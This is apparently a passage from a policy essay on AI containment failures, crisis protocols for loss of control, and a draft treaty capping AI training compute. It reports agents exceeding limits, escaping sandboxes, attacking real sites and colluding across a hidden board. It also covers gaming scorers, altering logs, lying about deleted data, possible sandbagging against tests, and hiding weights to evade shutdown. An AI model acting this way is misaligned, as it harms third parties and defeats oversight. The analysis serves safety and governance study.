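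People can answer particular cases of an undecidable problem, as the paper's own example of the "busy beaver" shows. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, on a very simple kind of computer with a fixed number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines still lacked a proof that they run forever. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Settling it took decades for machines with five states, and a frontier model has billions of parameters or more.

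Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about restricted programs. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and a fully general programming language, so existing verification methods could not handle it. That may be true, but the theorem does not prove it. They also acknowledge that people already run billions of ordinary programs without a formal guarantee of safety. The theorem applies to a phone app as much as to a superintelligence, so we can learn little from it about how likely a particular container is to fail.

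### Which boundaries failed in July 2026

The containers that failed at OpenAI in July 2026 had much more ordinary weaknesses. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, without the safeguards it uses for public products. The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed test environment.

The separation between agents failed first. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Wijk and colleagues identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Working together, they pursued goals that none could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The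 barrier between the test environment and the internet then failed, and OpenAI's monitors did not alert the researchers running the test.

The agents' behaviour resembled the Super Mario example from ten years earlier. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks as intended, and put most of their effort into making the automated scorer accept those answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also tried to alter records of their own actions. At least three of the six requirements from 2016 were therefore unmet: blocking unintended channels, isolating tests from one another, and running reliable checks.

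The tasks made the agents harder to contain. OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. The hardest 22% of the tasks accounted for 93% of those discussed on the message board. A developer can reduce this pressure with little effort by checking that tasks have solutions and limiting how long agents can spend on them, although some useful research problems may turn out to be impossible.

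The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, after an internal alert on 19 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have led to a faster response. Even a perfect stop button would not have helped that week, because nobody knew there was a reason to press it.

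The company later described another incident, on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This time the damage was inside the company, where a compromised system could affect the evidence developers use to decide whether a model is safe.

### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It also rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. Sandboxes now limit the files, tools and networks that models can use. Virtual machines, which act as separate computers on shared hardware, keep workloads apart. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes these changes in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026).

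On 20 September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, a research model in training nevertheless gained limited internet access. The barrier to the internet had failed again, but detection had improved. This time OpenAI's own monitoring caught the access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A central system called Control Room tracks running jobs and can block a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The infrastructure that runs the models enforces the order, so research teams do not have to build their own off switches. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs also stop producing output. When monitors detect that a model has reached the real internet, they alert the security team and automatically pause the job. This is close to what Babcock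 and colleagues asked for.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a company, but 700 agents each taking one action per second could take 24,500 actions before the last one stopped. A central stop also cannot undo what they have already done or reach a copy running on somebody else's computers.

OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for holes in the containment, which should find many flaws before other models do. But the method relies on the models reporting what they find. Astra could deliberately underperform in OpenAI's tests without being detected, so a failed attempt to break out is weaker evidence that the containment works than it seems. Human testers and simpler checks of the network are still useful, even if they find fewer flaws.

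OpenAI acknowledges that even several layers of isolation cannot guarantee containment of a more capable model, according to 凤凰网. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July incident showed isolation alone was not enough. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

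### Buying time for something else

Even temporary containment could be valuable. Researchers could study a dangerous model, correct its training and test other safeguards before giving it more access. The extra time helps only if they use it for this work. If a company spends two years of successful containment building a much stronger model, it may end up with a model that is harder to contain and only the same containment methods.

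Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to control them, written as *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*). Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula cannot predict when containment will fail. They also point out that a widening gap does not in itself mean that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have some margin. OpenAI had no such margin in July 2026, although the models involved were well short of superintelligence.

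Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that no such margin would last against superintelligence. His paper *Control Inversion* defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Containment mainly lets people set boundaries and shut the system down, and gives them some power to override its decisions. It would not help them understand the system or change its goals, even if it worked.

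Aguirre first argues that control puts people in a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and that they will lose whatever restrictions they start with. Sienicki and Sienicki fairly caution that not every capable AI has to seek power or resist intervention. But the agents in July broke through barriers to get a better score, so a container may have to withstand determined attacks even from a system with quite limited aims. Aguirre's argument is weakest for a physically isolated machine that answers a few multiple-choice questions, because intelligence alone cannot restore a missing physical connection. However, such a machine would do very little of what people want from superintelligence.

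His second argument is about speed and complexity. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the staff at a rapidly growing company. During the executive's working day, the staff get through ten weeks of work. Even if they were all loyal, the executive would not really be running the company. At that ratio, OpenAI's 35 seconds would be like half an hour for the system. Operators could make the system wait for approval at every step, but they would lose most of the benefit of its speed and might still not understand what they were approving.

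The third argument is that competition and commercial pressure undermine strict control. This is too strong if it means that companies never accept controls that slow their work. OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days and took frontier training off the live internet, and both slowed its research. But pausing for days is a much smaller sacrifice than keeping a superintelligence in heavy containment for years while rivals offer full access to theirs.

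Aguirre allows a possible exception for formally verified systems that are developed with extreme care and whose capabilities people expand gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. Formal verification is also the route that the computability theorem leaves open. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will behave well in general, but engineers can prove some things about the simpler software around it, for example that a gateway passes only messages in an approved format. Such a proof would not cover what people do after reading the messages.

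Aguirre's case is therefore strongest against a superintelligence that people use and give broad access, and whose advice they cannot check. For systems nearer to human ability, OpenAI's record suggests that containment can improve quickly but cannot yet be the only safeguard. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. A developer can give an overly restricted model more access the next day, but may never recover a copy of the weights stolen because its containment was too lenient.

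## Crisis response when control fails

A crisis protocol is a plan, agreed in advance, that sets out who detects a serious AI incident, who declares an emergency, who stops the system and how services are restored. Governments have long had such plans for floods and reactor accidents. For AI, most of the detailed designs are still proposals from 2025 and 2026, and American and European laws deal mainly with reporting incidents.

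The proposals concern loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. No publicly known incident up to December 2026 was that serious. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events into three levels of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the level the US government treats as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. On this scale, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation.

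Four other designs focus on different steps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, looks for gaps in detection, escalation and containment. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes warning indicators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches emergency measures to the severity of an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) fits developers' safety policies into China's existing emergency system.

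| Design | Steps it develops most | How it sorts incidents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Detection, escalation, containment | Calls for shared criteria | No threshold for an emergency |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Early warning | Six warning levels | What to do at each level |
| Gruetzemacher | Halting, removal, recovery | Deliberate or accidental, in three severity classes | Detection and verification |
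| Apollo Research | Limits on where AI works and what it can reach | Deviation, bounded, strict | Details of the emergency plans it calls for |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prevention and monitoring | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Response and recovery, which it covers briefly |

A government could not combine these designs as they stand, because they define loss of control differently. An event that raises the Institute's warning level may be far too small to fall under Gruetzemacher's framework.

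### Warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs they would expect before an attack and then watch for them. Their seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that fitted the training but not the real task, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. By February 2026 they had found examples of all seven. In one case from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that nobody could restore the data.

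Their warning scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products, and level 3 includes consistent patterns across several products. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, the control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work.

The events of 2026 fit this scale badly. The attack on Hugging Face began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed a real company and the agents tried to alter records of what they had done, which suggests level 4. A better scale would separate where an incident starts from what it affects. The levels also describe the state of AI in general, so they could help a government decide how many people to assign to the problem, but they wouldn't help an engineer decide when to stop a particular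 agent.

Developers hold most of the information needed for early warning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the US government regularly interview developers' employees, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place inspectors inside the companies, as it does at nuclear plants. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to embedded evaluators, who are similar but are there by invitation and have no government powers.

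### Detection and the Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records show the tip marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

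The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported that they complained publicly about the delay. Two days after the call, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour on real websites and services. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal effects, notified every agency involved and briefed the White House.

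The Philadelphia case is a discouraging test of detection. The police had the false tip in their records but no reason to suspect that an AI system had written it. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to Claude. A spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it was not installed to guard against AI agents.

The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip, which better monitoring would shorten, and the time it took to notify the police. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the time to notify.

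Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents on 30 July. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

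The false briefing explains only part of this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. The company also reported that Claude never tried to hide the evidence in these incidents. Searching old transcripts would be much less reliable against a model that tried to hide evidence.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut detection from months to seconds, but it might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, since Claude was supposed to be using the web. After the October disclosures, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations,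 a blunter measure that does not depend on recognising bad behaviour.

Outsiders can help detect a loss of control, but not quickly. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of trace that an uncontrolled system might leave, such as conversations that users publish or unexpected connections between servers. They think the most reliable place to look is traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models. But they conclude that public information alone cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies keep most of the best evidence private.

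Some incidents would not look like an escape. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business had the routine task of fixing a bug. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent had legitimate access, so an alarm for escapes would not have gone off.

### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting gives a government its first chance to act on information that a developer holds. The deadlines depend on the kind of harm.

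| Rules | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, otherwise 15 days from discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, other deadlines for other harms |

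The Philadelphia tip would almost certainly fall outside SB 53. The law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. So a company could comply fully and never report the small incidents that would warn a regulator of a larger one. A second tier of reports, due perhaps monthly and carrying no penalty, would fill that gap with little extra work.

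The EU code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That encourages companies to report before they know whether they were at fault.

China builds on its general emergency system instead of a law about AI developers. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues explain that the country's Emergency Response Law has four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, rescuing people and limiting the harm, and rebuilding. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

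This gives Chinese officials an established way to assign responsibilities and mobilise resources. In early 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. But they were responding to data-security risks from software people had chosen to install. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules still mainly address harmful content and ordinary security. Their proposal, which they compare more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes, is for regulators to require frontier safety policies and tests for catastrophic risk.

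### Declaring an emergency

During a loss-of-control incident, a developer can stop its own model, and a cloud company can suspend a customer's account. Only a government can order unrelated companies to disconnect, and it may need emergency powers to do so. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so the officials in charge might have to set one during the crisis.

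They would also have to decide who was responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran four times, in which participants played the most senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Wrongly blaming China, for example, could lose them the cooperation they needed to stop the agents. Many also thought that the United States could do little once the agents had spread so widely. Four runs of a role-play cannot show what real officials would do, but attribution has been a problem in practice. In July, four days passed between Hugging Face announcing the attack and OpenAI discovering that its own agents were responsible.

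In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose giving national AI safety institutes a formal, funded role in crises and setting the conditions for emergency decisions in advance, subject to democratic accountability. A good trigger would be something staff can observe without first agreeing on what the AI system intends, such as "a copy of the model is running on computers its developer does not control" rather than "the model is seeking power".

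The United States has not settled who would have that authority. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the federal AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and legal powers. The United States and China have since announced a channel for AI incidents, but its usefulness depends on how much the sender knows about the incident and how accurate that information is.

### Halting the system

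Gruetzemacher argues that the right way to stop a system depends on whether it is working against its operators. Circuit breakers are suited to accidents. They act automatically and can be reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when conditions become unsafe. If AI trading agents are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, disconnecting them ends the problem.

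An adversarial system could adapt to such a measure, so Gruetzemacher proposes escalation for these cases. Each stronger step needs approval from a higher authority and stays in force until investigators confirm that the threat is gone. Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and he acknowledges that his framework lacks a way to tell. It would be sensible for them to trip the circuit breakers that cause little disruption immediately and treat the incident as adversarial until the evidence shows otherwise.

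His three severity classes are easiest to see in a single incident that gets worse. A research agent might, for example, copy itself to rented servers because it needs more computing power to finish an experiment.

| Class | What responders find | What they do | Who decides | Cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies in one data centre | Isolate machines, increase monitoring | The developer and the data centre's owner | Some customers lose service |
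| 1 | Copies at several cloud companies in three countries | Shut cloud regions, cut parts of the network | National governments together | Payments, deliveries and hospital records fail |
| 2 | Copies control power and factory systems, and operators cannot remove them | Shut down power and production | Heads of government | Food, water and medical care fail, possibly for billions of people |

At class 0, the developer needs only the data centre's logs and can stop the copies in minutes. Gruetzemacher's framework is for events that are extremely hard to reverse, so it is odd that it includes incidents this easy to end, but this is useful in practice because most incidents will start at class 0.

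At class 1, no company can see the whole incident. Each cloud provider knows only about its own customers, so a government has to combine the providers' reports. The government has no authority over servers abroad, so it must persuade other governments or violate their sovereignty. Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump from class 0 to class 1, because a system that has reached a second or third data centre has probably reached many.

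Class 2 is a last resort against a system about to take power from humanity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines some of the most extreme options, including a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics over a vast area. These could in principle work quickly and without other countries' consent, but they would also disable many of the systems people need to survive.

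### Weighing false alarms against delay

Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of measures when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measures would cause. Officials should apply this rule to the damage they expect, since by the time a spreading system has already done that much harm, stopping it may be impossible. They also have to allow for the chance that the alarm is false. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm if nobody acts, *e* the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. On average, shutting down is better than doing nothing if:

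*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a class 1 shutdown costs $20 billion and the incident would otherwise cost $500 billion. If the alarm has a 10% chance of being real and acting now would prevent 80% of the harm, the shutdown saves $40 billion on average, a net gain of $20 billion, so it is worth doing even though nine in ten such alarms are false.

Waiting might still be better. Suppose investigators could establish within six hours whether the alarm was real, but a shutdown would by then prevent only 60% of the harm, or $300 billion. The government would pay the $20 billion for a shutdown only in the one case in ten that needed it, so the average net gain would be 10% of ($300 billion − $20 billion), or $28 billion. If the system spread faster and a late shutdown prevented only 30% of the harm, the gain from waiting would fall to $13 billion, and acting at once would be better.

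Real officials would not know these numbers well and could not put such a precise dollar value on deaths from a power cut. But the calculation shows why making shutdowns less harmful is so valuable. If the same shutdown cost only $2 billion, acting at once would gain $38 billion and waiting for the six-hour investigation about $30 billion, even in the slower case. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power would make leaders more willing to act, because a mistaken shutdown would do less harm.

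The rate of false alarms also determines how much of the response to automate. If a detector raises one false alarm a month and a real incident happens once in ten years, it will raise about 120 false alarms for every real incident. A developer can afford that if each one idles a training run for an hour at a cost of $200,000, or $24 million over the decade, but no country could tolerate losing its power supply every month. Automatic stops therefore suit small, reversible measures, and Gruetzemacher generally advises against them for class 2.

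### Removing the threat and restoring services

A halted system may start again when people reconnect the network. After an accident, engineers might only have to disable the mechanism that let the agents coordinate, but an adversarial system might have prepared for the shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has divided its weights among thousands of home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once governments relax their measures. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would take up only 100 megabytes on each of 10,000 devices, though it would run very slowly.

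Developers and cloud companies would do most of the searching, since they have the logs and know what the model's files look like. AI might help them, and Vermeer considers specialised AI tools, including one that would hunt down the rogue system. Gruetzemacher points out that such a tool would probably need as much freedom as its target, so responders might be releasing a second system they could not fully control. Replacing the affected hardware would be much more reliable but enormously expensive. An official would eventually have to declare the threat gone, and none of the five designs gives a reliable test for that.

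Restoration should happen in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests that computers first return in a "safe mode" for checks, and that restarting large power plants should require two authorised people on site. He prioritises government, digital infrastructure, finance and supply chains. He also argues that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored services but concentrated power, so any law that lets a government close networks in an AI emergency should include an expiry date and a review by the legislature.

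### Learning from an incident and paying for it

Zhang and colleagues recommend blameless investigations, a common practice in the technology industry. Investigators look for what failed without trying to punish anyone, so that the people closest to an incident are more likely to be honest. Regular drills based on past incidents help people remember the lessons. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises produce better rules when institutions and expertise already exist. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks, while the response to Covid-19 was much more disjointed.

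Courts, however, have to assign blame. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI*. The case is less than three weeks old. Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend on what OpenAI knew about its agents beforehand and how it responded. OpenAI has publicly admitted that its monitoring had gaps and that it missed early signals. These admissions help other developers avoid the same mistakes, but they could also help California's lawyers.

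Unlike a blameless investigation, liability gives companies a reason to spend money on preventing incidents. But if every honest report becomes evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will advise it to write less. In aviation, American law compromises by keeping the federal safety board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages while letting the people suing gather the facts for themselves. A similar rule for AI would let investigators publish their conclusions quickly without protecting negligent companies from damages.

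### Whether a response would come too late

Crisis response plans may be useless against a superintelligence. It could hide until nobody could shut it down, learn the response plan, and act before officials could meet. Gruetzemacher accepts that control may be impossible to regain in some cases, and in what Apollo Research calls strict loss of control, nobody would be left to respond.

Defenders of crisis planning reply that weaker systems will cause trouble first. The July attack supports this view because the agents were far from superintelligent, left evidence, and did not prevent people from responding. Gruetzemacher adds that a system that expected to be replaced might risk acting before it was strong enough to win. A government that had rehearsed its response could stop such a system and save many lives.

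This reply is right about the order of events, but success against weaker systems may not prepare people for stronger ones. Investigators who search logs for the agents of 2026 learn to rely on evidence that a more capable system might not leave. Physical measures are more likely to remain useful. Gruetzemacher's examples include power stations that people can shut down by hand and robots whose hardware stops working without regular authorisation from humans. A system cannot use persuasion to disable a mechanical switch, but it might persuade the operator not to use it. Gruetzemacher also hopes that such preparations would deter a system from attempting a takeover, but that assumes the system weighs its chances as a cautious rival would.

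Apollo Research warns of a longer-term problem, which begins once an advanced system has enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause a disaster. Safety then depends on that malfunction never happening, and each change to the system or its access creates a new risk. If the chance of disaster were a constant 2% a year, one would be about as likely as not within 35 years. Better emergency plans could reduce the harm, but Apollo Research's first recommendation is to avoid or delay reaching that point, in part by keeping highly capable systems out of high-stakes settings and sometimes by not deploying them at all.

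## International limits on AI development and how they would be verified

If people cannot rely on containing a superintelligence, they can decide not to build one until they know how to control it. That decision would have to cover every country able to build one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but did not restrict other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

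### The case for waiting

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research organisation, argue from how AI is made. Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers rather than by writing in its goals, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or edit them by hand. Developers still struggle to stop models from cheating on tasks or lying to users, which should be much easier than controlling a superintelligence. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting the mistake, so there might be no second attempt. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop well short of the dangerous point.

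They add that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, far more than any regulator would accept from a nuclear plant. That figure is a summary of opinions, whereas nuclear regulators have decades of data on how parts fail. The argument would still hold if the figure were much lower, since a 0.1% chance of extinction would also be intolerable in a power station. But it depends on a halt being workable and doing less harm than the risk it removes.

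Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Bills to ban superintelligent AI had by then appeared in both Britain and the United States, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). A national ban would leave other countries free to continue developing it, so MIRI drafted a treaty.

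### Who joins and what they give up

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles and is meant as an example for negotiators to change. The United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. These two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. Countries that stayed out generally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

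The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft limits the number of computing operations a training run can use, and treats any unauthorised run above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
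| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report of code and data, approved methods only, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> of further training for an existing model | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the draft would have banned it. People could keep using existing models.

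These rules would concentrate a lot of power in the American and Chinese governments. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries lead the field anyway, and that on the present course between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good answer to someone who prefers the race, but it doesn't address the objection of a country like Brazil, which could oppose the race and still want a vote on the council.

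### How long a small cluster would need

Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a facility open to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

The registration line is useful only if a cluster just below it cannot do much harm. The time *t* that a cluster needs for a training run of *C* operations is:

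*t* = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u*)

Here *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the speed of each chip and *u* is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that speeds up training. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips do about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach the cap of 10<sup>24</sup>. With 16-bit numbers the chips run at half the speed, so both times double.

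Two years is long enough to discourage someone from training a large model from scratch, but the 16-chip line protects much less against further training of an existing model. The same 16 chips would reach the cap on further training, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, in 73 days. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. The largest might not fit in the memory of such a small cluster during training, but many would.

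A cheating government would hide far more than 16 chips. The table uses the same assumptions and counts only the chips' own electricity use, at 700 watts each.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Power | Best ways for other countries to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kW | Chip sales records, informants |
| 100 | 117 days | 70 kW | Sales records, informants, inspections |
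| 1,000 | 12 days | 0.7 MW | Sales records, informants, inspections, with some help from satellites |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 MW | Satellites and electricity use, as well as records, informants and inspections |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 70 MW | Satellites and electricity use, as well as records, informants and inspections |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. The objection that countries would run covert projects is therefore strongest for sites with a few hundred to a few thousand chips, which could exceed the cap within weeks and might look like ordinary buildings from above. Smuggling makes detection harder because sales records would be least reliable for smuggled chips. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and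 one million H100s into China.

New chips are much easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site. A cheating government would have to rely mostly on chips it had hidden before the treaty, and those would age and break down. Even if a hidden cluster exceeded the cap, it would not necessarily produce a superintelligence, because the cap is deliberately set far below the level that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous.

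### Why the draft restricts research

A cap on computation becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues, like Genewein and colleagues, assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To offset this, the registration threshold would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then be inspecting home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

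The draft therefore bans or controls research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans or controls work on better AI chips and on methods that spread a training run across many small sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Officials from the United States and China would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. That is few enough people to monitor, but a small group pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers could escape notice.

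The objection about surveillance is much stronger here than for chips. Counting chips in a data centre reveals little about anyone's private life, but enforcing these rules would mean monitoring people because of what they know. Scher and colleagues point to the American law that treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, although the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. They also suggest narrow powers and transparency to prevent abuse. Those safeguards would be much less effective in countries without independent courts.

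AI may undermine this part of the plan. As models lead more of the research at companies such as Anthropic, a handful of people with a strong model could do work that used to take hundreds, leaving fewer people to interview. Scher and colleagues warned that once models can do much of AI research, governments will have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them. In August 2025 they judged that existing models had not clearly reached that point, but that is much harder to say now. Inspecting what people ask of a model is also far more intrusive than counting chips.

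### Inspection, force and an end to the halt

A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. No country would have to accept more than 20 a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired the mechanism, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. Negotiators could remove the veto by copying that rule.

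The United States and China would also use their own satellites and spies to look for violations. The draft promises asylum and protection from retaliation to people who report violations. These informants may be the best safeguard against cheating by a great power, because even a secret data centre needs electricians, technicians and researchers.

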